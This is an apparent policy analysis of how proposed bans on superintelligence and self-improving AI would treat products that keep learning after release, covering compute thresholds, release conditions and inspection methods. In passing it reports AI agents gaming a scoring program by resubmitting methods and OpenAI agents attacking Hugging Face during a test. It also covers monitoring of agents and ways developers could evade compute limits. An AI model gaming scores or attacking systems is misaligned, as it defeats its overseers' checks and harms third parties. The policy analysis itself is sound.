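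AlphaFold is extremely good at one narrow task, but it runs only when a scientist uses it. A self-driving car acts without moment-to-moment instructions, but it can only drive. An ordinary chatbot can discuss almost anything, but it responds only when prompted. Aguirre would apply stricter safety requirements to systems that are strong in more of these properties (capability, autonomy and generality), and would use caps on computing power for the outright ban. An advocate who wanted a simpler law could propose banning systems that combine all three.

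That ban would still let learning products improve a great deal. The building supplier's assistant could become better at purchasing than any human clerk, as long as it stayed narrow or people kept approving its orders. Autonomy is also fairly easy to inspect, because an official can read a system's permissions to see what it may do without human approval.

But a customer can change those permissions in an afternoon. A highly capable, general assistant that asks before acting would then gain the autonomy it lacked without learning anything. The law would have to apply to customers as well as developers, or include something like the American wording on easy modification. It would also need a scale for each property, and there is no agreed scale for generality or autonomy.

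Commercial pressure is a further difficulty. Patel compares these models to experienced staff, whom employers value because they are competent, can turn to different tasks and don't need supervision. The products most like such staff would come closest to the banned combination. Aguirre's test would allow most specialised tools, but it could prohibit what some continual-learning companies eventually hope to sell.

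### Proving a breach before the harm

Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes the UK bill as defining superintelligence "by its outcomes". The legal objection to such a definition is that a breach may become clear only after the harm. For example, the most convincing proof that a system can defeat the police would be that it had already done so, when a prosecution would be of little use. Until then, the developer's lawyers can argue that nobody has shown the system has this ability. They also cannot tell the company in advance which training run would be illegal.

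The UK draft covers a system that "can" cause serious damage and makes it an offence to try to build one, so its wording does not require any harm to have occurred. But prosecutors still need evidence of what the system can do, and inspectors cannot run a realistic test against the British armed forces.

If the law covers precursors, regulators can act earlier, which answers the lawyer's objection. An inspector can test whether a system can break into a copy of a company's network, then repeat the test after the system has been learning for three months. Under the draft, inspectors could test a system without letting its developer watch or keep the results, which would make it harder to train the system to pass. If the system's hacking ability had risen sharply, ministers could order the developer to stop long before it could threaten the state.

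This answers much of the objection, but a developer still could not know exactly which improvements would count as significant. Under the draft, an improvement is significant if an expert would see it as a meaningful increase, and any numerical thresholds in the regulations would be evidence, not conclusive proof. Even so, a court can deal with a dispute over hacking scores much more easily than one over whether a system could subvert the government.

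Earlier triggers also affect more ordinary products. If the law intervenes when a system becomes somewhat better at hacking, it will catch some assistants that have only become better at programming. Regulators could raise the threshold to spare them, but would then have less time to act. Advocates who seek to ban superintelligence instead of self-improvement still face this choice, but only for a few dangerous skills.

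Companies could design their products around an exact list of precursors, and a dangerous ability missing from the list would be legal until ministers added it. The broad definition still applies when the list is incomplete, so the UK draft is right to include both.

### A diabetes assistant that keeps learning

Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to suggest insulin doses. A doctor approves each dose, and every night the assistant updates its weights from the doctors' corrections. Its original training used fewer than 10²⁵ operations, so the American pause does not apply. Over several years the assistant learns much more than its developer intended. The table shows when each rule would first cover the assistant, taking the American definition from the sponsors' later release and treating Aguirre's combination as a ban.

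| Change in the assistant | UK definition of superintelligence | UK precursor rules | American definition | Aguirre's combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests better doses than specialists | No | Minimal precautions at most | No | No |
| Surpasses doctors across medicine | No | Only if dangerous skills improve too | No | No |
| Becomes highly persuasive with patients | No | Possibly | No | No |
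| Treats patients without approval | No | Unchanged | No | Possibly |
| Designs its own training methods without approval | No | Yes, if it does substantial AI research | No | Unchanged |
| Surpasses people in most fields | Only if it can defeat the authorities | Probably | Yes | Yes, if it still acts alone |

The assistant could become the best doctor in the world without meeting either country's definition of superintelligence. Most advocates probably want this, since Miotti has promised to leave benign specialised AI alone. The American summary of 3 September would have been stricter, because medicine includes diagnosis, calculation, writing and conversation, and a prosecutor could have argued that matching doctors meant matching humans across a broad range of tasks.

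Persuasion is harder to judge. A good assistant may learn to calm a frightened patient who refuses an injection. The UK draft's manipulation skill covers only the ability to persuade people to do things that would foreseeably cause serious harm or threaten public safety, public health or national security. But a system that can talk someone into a safe injection may also be able to talk them into an overdose. The system's knowledge of drugs raises a similar problem, because the skill of developing dangerous technology includes independently designing chemical weapons. The developer would have to test for both skills, even though it didn't intend the system to have them.

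Aguirre's test responds to a different change, a gain in autonomy. When the hospital lets the assistant treat patients without approval, the assistant immediately becomes more autonomous, though its knowledge stays the same. Whether it then has all three properties depends on how the law measures generality. A system that can do everything a hospital doctor does is narrower than a chatbot but broader than AlphaFold.

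The ban on automated AI research would apply once the assistant did substantial work on its own training methods without approval, even if it still knew only medicine. The American definition would not cover the assistant at that point, though the bill's separate provisions against AI developing AI might. The words "can easily be modified" could also make the definition apply sooner, if regulators could show that the new methods would soon make the assistant outperform people in most fields.

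All the earlier triggers depend on someone testing a dosing assistant for skills that have little to do with insulin. The UK draft makes precautions proportionate to risk, so a regulator might reasonably consider a diabetes product low-risk at release and ask for almost no precautions. The regulations would therefore need to require periodic basic tests of all four precursor skills for any product that keeps learning.

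## Making the ban temporary until alignment improves

An advocate could offer the continual-learning industry a temporary ban. Companies could not sell assistants that learn on the job until researchers knew how to keep such systems aligned, meaning that they reliably do what people intend. How much this concedes depends on what would end the ban, and on whether it would expire or continue if nobody acted.

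### A date, a vote or a test

A fixed-term ban ends on a date written into the law, whatever researchers have learned by then. Anyone who wants it to continue has to get a new law passed. The American ban on large ammunition magazines had a ten-year term and lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it.

A renewable ban also expires, but the law sets out who can extend it. ControlAI's UK draft, for example, would allow ministers to renew six-month emergency orders. Supporters have to show at each renewal that the danger remains.

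A conditional ban of this kind stays in force until developers show that their systems are safe enough.

| Design | If nobody acts | Who has to make the case |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | The ban ends | Supporters who want a new ban |
| Renewable | The ban ends | Supporters, at every renewal |
| Conditional | The ban continues | Developers who want it lifted |

When the evidence is unclear, a ban's default determines whether it continues. If experts were evenly split after five years on whether learning assistants were safe, a renewable ban would probably lapse, while a conditional ban would continue. An advocate who expects the experts to stay divided therefore gives up much more by accepting a renewable ban than a conditional one.

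### Release conditions on offer

The Future of Life Institute has tried both a time period and a condition. According to thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, its March 2023 letter called for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter did not set a level of safety that developers had to reach. The office of Representative Sherman says the pause "didn't happen."

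The institute's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence but sets no end date. The prohibition would end only with "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and with "strong public buy-in". In Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), the institute's press release, the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes the proposal as a demand for adequate safety measures, not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

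Neither condition is precise. The signatories did not specify which scientists count, or how many of them make a consensus. The scientists who know the systems best often work for the companies that want the prohibition lifted. A scientific consensus might also help to create public buy-in. In a poll that the institute released with the statement, 64 per cent of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

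The policy analyst Dean Ball objected to the condition for lifting the ban. In an exchange thezvi reproduces, Ball wrote that he would have stayed silent if the statement had just said "never", and that "until proven safe" worried him because he couldn't see how existing research would proceed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a signatory who used to work at OpenAI, was surprised because he had read the clause as a gesture towards people like Ball. thezvi thinks nobody can prove a superintelligence safe, and that the most anyone can do is reduce the risk to an acceptable level. One of his readers doubted that any technology since fire had ever met both conditions, in which case the prohibition would be permanent in practice.

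The reader overstates the problem, because medicines regulators routinely make companies show that a new drug is safe enough and still approve many drugs. But those regulators can specify the trials in advance and start with a small number of patients. The statement has no equivalent of a trial, so advocates would have to write one to turn it into law.

OpenAI has adopted a similar position on self-improvement. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the company wrote that nobody should pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", and that the decision must depend on human control and "informed democratic choices". These conditions are close to the statement's two, but the passage does not call for a ban until they are met.

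Other conditions concern institutions instead of science. The temporary pause in the Sanders–Casar Act would last until a federal regulator had established rules and reviews. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Senator Sanders' office, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress enacts safeguards against the dangers of AI. Gizmodo reports that those laws would have to meet specific requirements. These conditions are much easier to judge than a scientific consensus, because anyone can check whether an agency exists or a law has passed. But legislators could meet them without any progress in alignment.

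The 2025 statement would not restrict the building supplier's assistant. The Pro-Human Declaration, which a coalition of conservative, progressive and civil-society groups published in March 2026, is stricter. According to AIChief, the coalition wants a moratorium on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and democratic consent, but would prohibit designs capable of autonomous self-improvement outright. Meeting those two conditions would therefore not lift the ban on a company's assistant that schedules its own nightly training.

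### Evidence about a system that keeps changing

If a temporary ban did cover products that keep learning, the condition for lifting it would have to account for that learning. *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* observes that nearly all alignment methods aim to make a frozen set of weights behave well. Patel knows of little research on how to guarantee that a constantly updated model will never become deceptive. He compares the problem to raising children, who pick up ideas their parents didn't choose and need values strong enough to handle them. Before lifting the ban, a regulator would need evidence that an assistant will stay honest whatever it learns later.

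A rough calculation shows how much evidence this could take. Suppose a regulator wants to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one update in 1,000 makes an assistant deceptive. If the updates are independent, it has to examine about 3,000 of them without finding a failure, because

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

A developer could simulate 3,000 updates. But if it has 1,000 customers whose assistants train every night, a product that only just passed could still produce one deceptive assistant a night. Getting below one a year would require a failure rate under one in 365,000, and the regulator would need to see about 1.1 million clean updates.

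Real updates are not independent either. They start from the same model, and clerks in different offices make similar corrections, so one flaw could appear in hundreds of assistants at once. The regulator would need a varied sample as well as a large one, including corrections written to mislead the assistant, and assistants whose notes and tools had changed along with their weights. It could accept weaker evidence where a developer can detect and reverse a bad update. That is reasonable for an assistant that handles purchase orders, but not for one that helps to design AI, because its work would remain in use after the update was reversed.

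InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman think even a fully aligned system could escape human control if it far exceeded what people can understand. They propose shared safety standards that would limit how far superintelligent systems may surpass people, and these limits could change as confidence in alignment and security grows. OpenAI says society has to decide how wide that gap may become. At each threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. This would replace a single decision to lift a ban with a series of smaller ones, which suits a technology that improves gradually. Altman and Brockman left open who would enforce the limits.

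Their preferred metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. It would also miss much of continual learning, because the purchasing assistant could fill a file with useful notes and become far better at its job without any change in the underlying model's perplexity.

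### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Alignment research might speed up, because AI systems have begun to do some of it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to each of ten known alignment faults, including deception, flattery and cheating on tasks. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up. Once a monitor had approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agent repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

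The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If a model was honest in 60 per cent of cases and training raised that to 80 per cent, the method closed half the gap to 100 per cent. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share closed across three to five benchmarks. This mean falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The program also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

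The agents made progress on all ten faults. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the faults, and the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favors the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The monitoring caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance.

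In another experiment, closer to what a laboratory might do, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the model Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

These results are encouraging for faults that can already be measured. But the researchers did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. That is the most important test for a release condition on continual learning, because a learning assistant undergoes further training every night. The researchers also warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because serious faults may show up only in work that lasts for days, and an agent cannot try hundreds of fixes if each takes a week to test.

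Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research could produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Much of alignment research depends on judgements that people make badly, such as what a test score implies about real-world behaviour. Agents trained to produce work that reviewers approve will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss.

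The agents may also make similar mistakes, because they share weights and training data. Suppose a deceptive system has a one in ten chance of passing each of five tests. If the tests fail independently, its chance of passing all five is one in 100,000, but if they always fail together, it is one in ten. A regulator who counted the five results as separate evidence would then underestimate the chance by a factor of 10,000. Bowkis and colleagues assume that each generation of agents has fixed abilities after release, so continual learning would make the assessment harder than the one they describe.

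A temporary ban could also obstruct the alignment research needed to lift it. When Sonnet 5 trains Opus 4.8, one AI system plays a major role in improving another, which ControlAI's 2024 plan would forbid. The UK draft would probably forbid it too, unless people had approved the method at each stage. This supports Ball's worry about existing research. A conditional ban needs an exception for alignment work, perhaps only in supervised laboratories, and its drafters would have to distinguish that work from research that makes models more capable.

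### OpenAI's safety cases

The developer's proof could take the form of a safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and trace it to safety-critical industries. A safety case suits a conditional ban because the developer has to make the argument and others can challenge it.

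On 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed guidelines for making AI training safer. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers would remove tasks that reward cheating from their training data and track whether models recognise when they are being tested. They would also keep tamper-proof records of agents' activity and use a system that pauses a run when it detects misconduct. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

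The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. They exclude deployment, where continual learning happens. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes and described one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before its public release.

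This later scheme covers deployment but still treats it as a stage that follows training. OpenAI relies on isolation during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. After release, it relies more on alignment. A model that learns from its users would be training while in public use, so it would need both the isolation used in training and the access that comes with release. A company making a safety case for such a product would have to argue that monitoring can replace isolation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI already has a monitoring system that aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the work it covers. That is quick enough for a nightly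 training job but may be too slow for an agent that is inside someone else's network.

### Company pauses in 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI applied a release condition to itself. It had discovered that its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and early evidence suggested that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards during the development of any model at that level, not just before release. For two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment and, as Help Net Security reports, it held back its largest planned run until it had "more evidence of alignment". According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, the run restarted on 28 August, ten days after the company announced the hold. The evidence may have been good,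 but OpenAI both set the condition and decided when it had been met.

Later in the year the company suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. According to InfoCom, it said publicly that the suspension hurt its competitive position and that it had acted without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

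Promises about future pauses have held up less well. The Office of Senator Sanders quotes earlier pledges from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, including Anthropic's 2023 commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if they outpaced its safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, Semafor reported, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company has the most to lose from pausing when a rival is close, so Anthropic removed the promise where outsiders most needed it. Sanders's office goes too far in claiming that none of the three has taken meaningful steps, given OpenAI's pauses. But those pauses lasted weeks, and each company could end its own whenever it chose.

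The companies mostly ask for a pause that binds everyone. Lord Hunt told the House of Lords that Demis Hassabis had said in January he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed (Hansard, 2026). In June, Anthropic asked for the option of a coordinated slowdown that would let alignment research catch up. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who gives such a slowdown "zero chance". Lord Tarassenko said in the same Lords debate that a moratorium would be unenforceable. A national law would at least prevent a company from rewriting the condition for ending its own pause. But it would not bind a rival abroad, and pressure to relax the condition would then fall on the legislature.

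### The pause on gain-of-function research

The United States has temporarily halted dangerous research before. On 17 October 2014 the government stopped new federal funding for some gain-of-function experiments, which give a virus new abilities. The halt covered experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible among mammals through the air. The government also asked scientists who already had funding to stop voluntarily. Laboratories with private or foreign money could continue.

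The pause covered tests on naturally occurring viruses only if the tests were likely to make the viruses more dangerous. The head of a funding agency could also exempt work that was urgently needed for public health or national security. The National Institutes of Health identified 21 affected projects and eventually let ten of them proceed, including some work on MERS, which was then killing people in the Middle East.

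An advisory board spent more than a year on the question, and consultants produced a long analysis of risks and benefits. On 19 December 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a procedure for reviewing proposals that might create dangerous pathogens, and funding became available again the same day. In effect, the pause ended because new rules were in place, not because the experiments had been found to be safe. The Sanders–Casar pause has a similar release condition.

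Critics found the replacement secretive and narrow. In 2019 *Science* revealed that the department's panel had approved two influenza projects without announcing it, and the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Tom Inglesby complained in *The Washington Post* that the public could not see who was on the panel or how it reasoned. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office reported that the department had not explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant, the test agencies used to decide which projects to send for review. Advocates who accept a temporary AI ban that lasts "until rules exist" can expect similar arguments. They would do better to write the minimum content of the rules, and a duty to publish decisions, into the ban itself.

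### What builds up during a pause

Virologists who stopped an experiment in 2014 could resume roughly where they had left off. AI developers might resume much further ahead, because a pause on training does not stop people from finding better ways to train. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after a two-year pause the same computing power is worth

3 × 3 = 9

times as much. At six times a year, which might be possible if AI systems do much of the research, it is worth 36 times as much.

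| Efficiency gain per year | Value of the same compute after two years | Run that then equals 10²⁵ FLOP today |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 times | About 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 6 times | 36 times | About 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP |

The last column matters for any ban that relies on a compute threshold, because a law that kept its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP for two years would end up permitting systems it had prohibited at the start.

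Companies can also accumulate chips during the pause. One that doubles its computing power every year has four times as much by the end, and its first large run could be worth 36 times today's, or 144 times at the faster rate. It would have reached the same figures without a pause. On these assumptions, a pause on training alone delays powerful systems only until it ends, when developers catch up in a single run.

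They would probably fall somewhat short of that. Some methods can be shown to work only in very large runs, which the pause would forbid, and researchers would have to use older models in the meantime. But the jump would also skip the models in between. If Amodei is right that researchers learn about danger mainly from models strong enough to display it, they would face a much stronger model without having been able to study the intermediate ones.

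Extending the pause to algorithms would reduce the build-up, but governments would find it very hard to police ideas and small experiments, and alignment researchers need many of the same methods. Lifting the ban in stages is more practical. Suppose each new model may use at most three times as much effective computing power as the last, counting better algorithms as well as extra chips. Each model must also pass the release tests before work on the next begins. Developers would need two steps to use up a ninefold build-up and four for a 36-fold one. At six months a step, that would add one year in the first case and two in the second.

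Products that learn from use would also build up unused training data during a ban. If the building supplier's clerks make 20 corrections a day, 250 working days a year, a two-year pause would leave a backlog of 10,000, and a developer with 1,000 such customers would have ten million. The developer could train on all of them the first night after the ban ended. A regulator that had tested the assistant only on nightly batches of 20 would know very little about what that update might do, so the law should require developers to work through the backlog in batches no larger than those the regulator tested.

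## Keeping a full ban and counting learning as training

Some advocates would make none of these concessions to continual learning. An exception requires deciding in advance which kinds of learning are harmless, and they doubt that anyone can. According to *Why a research ban?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, nobody knows how many breakthroughs separate today's AI from systems that could build smarter AI themselves, and it might be one or five. A better method of learning on the job could be one of them, and its inventors might not realize this until after they release it. MIRI's governance researchers compare continuing AI development to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and say the right decision is to brake.

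Delay also makes a ban harder to enforce, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, use an estimate that the computing power needed falls to a third each year. At that rate, if inspectors had to watch every group of 16 leading AI chips today, in three years they would have to watch groups 27 times smaller, which is less than one chip. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven. Scher and colleagues worry particularly about an innovation that makes much better use of inference or fine-tuning, because it could arrive with little warning, and continual learning might be such an innovation.

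These are good reasons to distrust any list of harmless learning methods, but they make a weaker case for banning all learning, because the same ignorance applies to every kind of AI research. MIRI's own proposal limits the amount of training and allows smaller projects. MIRI's researchers call this a gamble that nobody can build superintelligence below the limit.

### The limits in MIRI's draft agreement

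The agreement would start with a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues present it as one way to put the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence into practice, and they expect it might have to last for decades. Its main limits apply to total training FLOP.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
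| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

MIRI estimates that a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about a million dollars. The Sanders–Casar pause starts at ten times that scale. MIRI deliberately set its limit below the leading models of 2025, partly because algorithms will have improved by the time governments sign an agreement.

The separate limit on post-training is meant for models that already exist when the agreement takes effect. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone can download many of them, so governments cannot withdraw those models but can try to prevent large modifications. Ordinary fine-tuning would mostly remain possible. It typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing power used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For DeepSeek-R1,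 which used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 1 per cent is 4 × 10²² FLOP, which is within the limit but enough to need approval.

Before starting, a developer seeking approval would have to submit its code, all its training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to agree in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more lenient, because approval is automatic if the agency does not respond within 30 days.

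Each country would have 120 days to bring every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into registered facilities. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a developer could not easily train a banned model on unregistered chips. The developer might spread the work across many small groups of chips. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) discusses this possibility.

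The draft also restricts research into better methods for training general AI, more efficient AI chips, and training methods designed to evade the FLOP limits, since better algorithms would otherwise weaken those limits. Some of this work could continue under monitoring, and the rest would be illegal. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. A method that helps an insulin assistant learn from doctors would therefore probably be allowed, but one that lets any language model learn quickly from a few examples probably would not.

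Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think inspectors could enforce the restrictions by interviewing technical staff and tracking their jobs, because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 such people. *Why a research ban?* guesses that making it illegal to publish new algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9 per cent of people, but cites no supporting study. The remaining 0.1 per cent would have a disproportionate effect, because everyone can use an algorithm once one person publishes it.

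### Exemptions and changes to the limits

The coalition's technical body could exempt safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its head considered safe. An exemption could permit training above 10²⁴ FLOP. The United States or China could veto an exemption, whereas the version on the book's website requires a two-thirds vote of a 15-member council. Office assistants are not among the listed examples, but their makers could apply for an exemption under the general wording.

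The head of the technical body could also change the FLOP limits immediately if waiting would endanger security. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. The technical body would test lawfully trained models to judge whether the limits needed to change.

Requiring both countries to agree prevents either government from relaxing the limits alone. It also lets either government block a stricter limit, and a fixed limit becomes looser every year as algorithms improve. MIRI has published an analysis suggesting that the computing power needed to match an existing capability might fall 60-fold a year. At that rate, after two years developers could match a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today with less than 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, far below the level that requires permission. The research restrictions would have to prevent most of that progress for the FLOP limits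 to remain useful.

### How inspectors would tell inference from training

The draft would let companies keep running existing models, so inspectors would have to verify that a data centre full of AI chips is answering users' questions and not training a new model. They could measure its power use, limit the connections between its chips, or rerun a sample of its declared work.

Limiting connections works because chips training a model together must repeatedly combine the weight changes each one computes. Inference needs much less data transfer. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, training means moving about 200 gigabytes at every step. The draft treats chips linked at more than 25 gigabits a second as one cluster, and at exactly that speed each step's transfer would take 64 seconds. If a step covers 4 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), a run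 of 10²⁴ FLOP has about 417,000 steps, and the transfers alone would take more than 300 days.

An update on 1 billion tokens has only 250 steps and would take about four and a half hours. If the model stored what it learned in an adapter with 0.4 per cent as many weights, the update would take about a minute. By these rough figures, a connection slow enough to obstruct a large training run may hardly affect a model that learns every night.

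Power readings would not help much either. A model performs about two operations per weight for each token during inference and about six during training. If the model processes 100 billion tokens a day for its users and learns from 1 billion of them, the learning takes only 3 per cent as much computation as the inference. An inspector could easily mistake the extra power use for normal variation in a busy service.

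Rerunning the work is more promising. If the weights are frozen, an inspector can give the declared model the same question and compare the answers. If the model learns, the inspector would need the weights from the day it gave the original answer. The inspector could also check the learning by starting from Monday's weights, repeating the declared update and comparing the result with Tuesday's weights. The draft's provision for rerunning declared work would allow this, although MIRI did not write it with continual learning in mind. The company would have to keep its training records and a copy of each day's weights.

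None of the draft's articles specifically covers learning during use. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish benign from dangerous AI activity. The draft's general rule for such cases is that operators must switch chips off if inspectors cannot be sure what the chips are doing. A company would therefore have to open its product's learning to inspection or give up that learning.

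Special hardware could spare inspectors from having to distinguish training a model from running one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers chips that can run models but are too inefficient to train them, and warns that developers could probably repurpose most of today's inference chips for training. If manufacturers succeeded in making such chips, the hardware would prevent the building supplier's nightly update as well as a laboratory's secret training run, and products could learn only by keeping notes.

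A bigger problem is that inference may no longer be harmless. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing AI was not clearly capable enough for its use to substantially advance superintelligence. They warned that governments would need more invasive controls on inference once AI could automate much of AI development. Anthropic's September 2026 figures on how much of its research Claude leads suggest that this point is approaching. Even if an inspector confirms that a laboratory's chips run only inference, they could still be doing AI research. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that governance researchers increasingly see limits on training compute as a useful initial screen that needs to be supplemented with separate rules for inference.

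### One billion tokens a day

Suppose a company runs a model with 100 billion active parameters, meaning the weights that take part in processing each token. Every day the model learns from 1 billion tokens of its users' work. The usual approximation for training is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

so each day's learning takes

6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

If inspectors add the updates together, the total passes 10²² FLOP on day 17, reaches the limit on further training of existing models on day 167, and passes 10²⁴ FLOP after about 4.6 years. The result depends heavily on what inspectors count. In the table, the model's original training used 15 trillion tokens and took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

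| What inspectors count | Passes 10²² (approval) | Passes 10²³ (limit for existing models) | Passes 10²⁴ (general limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each update separately | Never | Never | Never |
| All updates together | Day 17 | Day 167 | Day 1,667 |
| Updates and original training | Before the first update | Before the first update | Before the first update |

The draft avoids the last method for existing models by setting a separate limit on their further training. It is less clear about models trained after the agreement. If such a model used 9 × 10²³ FLOP in its original training and inspectors counted that compute, it too would reach the general limit on day 167.

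Counting each update separately would let a company evade the limits. It could train on 16.5 billion tokens every night, stay just below 10²² FLOP each time, and exceed 10²⁴ FLOP in total after 102 nights without asking for approval.

The draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters". If the whole service is one process, this definition favours adding the updates together, but the company's lawyers would say that each night's job is a separate process. The research restrictions cover methods designed to evade the limits, but a company that updates its model nightly to meet customer demand would have an innocent explanation. Drafters would need to state that all training of a model counts towards one total. That total would also have to include training of the model's copies, or a company could let ten copies learn separately and then merge them.

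If the updates are counted cumulatively, a company could not keep its product unchanged and still comply with the draft after day 16. Approval requires submitting all the training data in advance, but users would not have written it yet. The company could instead collect several months of users' work and submit it as one batch, but that is ordinary retraining, and inspectors would have access to the customers' documents. If the company continued without permission, it would be presumed under the draft to be trying to create superintelligence, even if it sold office software.

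It may seem unlikely that anyone would spend 4.6 years approaching a limit. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) explains that a long training run is normally a waste, because a later one with better chips, better algorithms and more money overtakes it. At current growth rates, the longest run worth starting lasts

1 / ln(1.37 × 3 × 3.5) ≈ 0.37 years,

or about four and a half months. The three factors are the yearly growth in computing power per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending. But a ban would try to slow all three. If their combined growth fell below about 25 per cent a year, even a run of 4.6 years would be worthwhile. A learning service also earns money from its first day, so its owner has less reason to wait.

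The building supplier is far below all of these limits. If its clerks make 20 corrections a day and each takes 500 tokens, updating a model of this size uses 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a night, and the total would reach 10²² after about 4,600 years. A developer that pooled the corrections of 1,000 such customers would need approval only after 4.6 years. The draft would mostly affect services that learn from very large amounts of work.

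### What users would keep and lose

MIRI's draft counts learning after release as training but does not ban all such learning. A full ban, with no exception for it, would have very different effects.

| Activity | MIRI's draft | Full ban on learning after release |
|---|---|---|
| Using today's chatbots | Legal | Legal |
| Keeping notes between sessions | Legal | Illegal if notes count as learning |
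| One firm's nightly adapter | Legal without approval | Illegal |
| A shared model learning from 1 billion tokens a day | Needs approval from day 17 if updates add up | Illegal |
| Training a new model above 10²⁴ FLOP | Illegal | Legal if its weights stay fixed after release |

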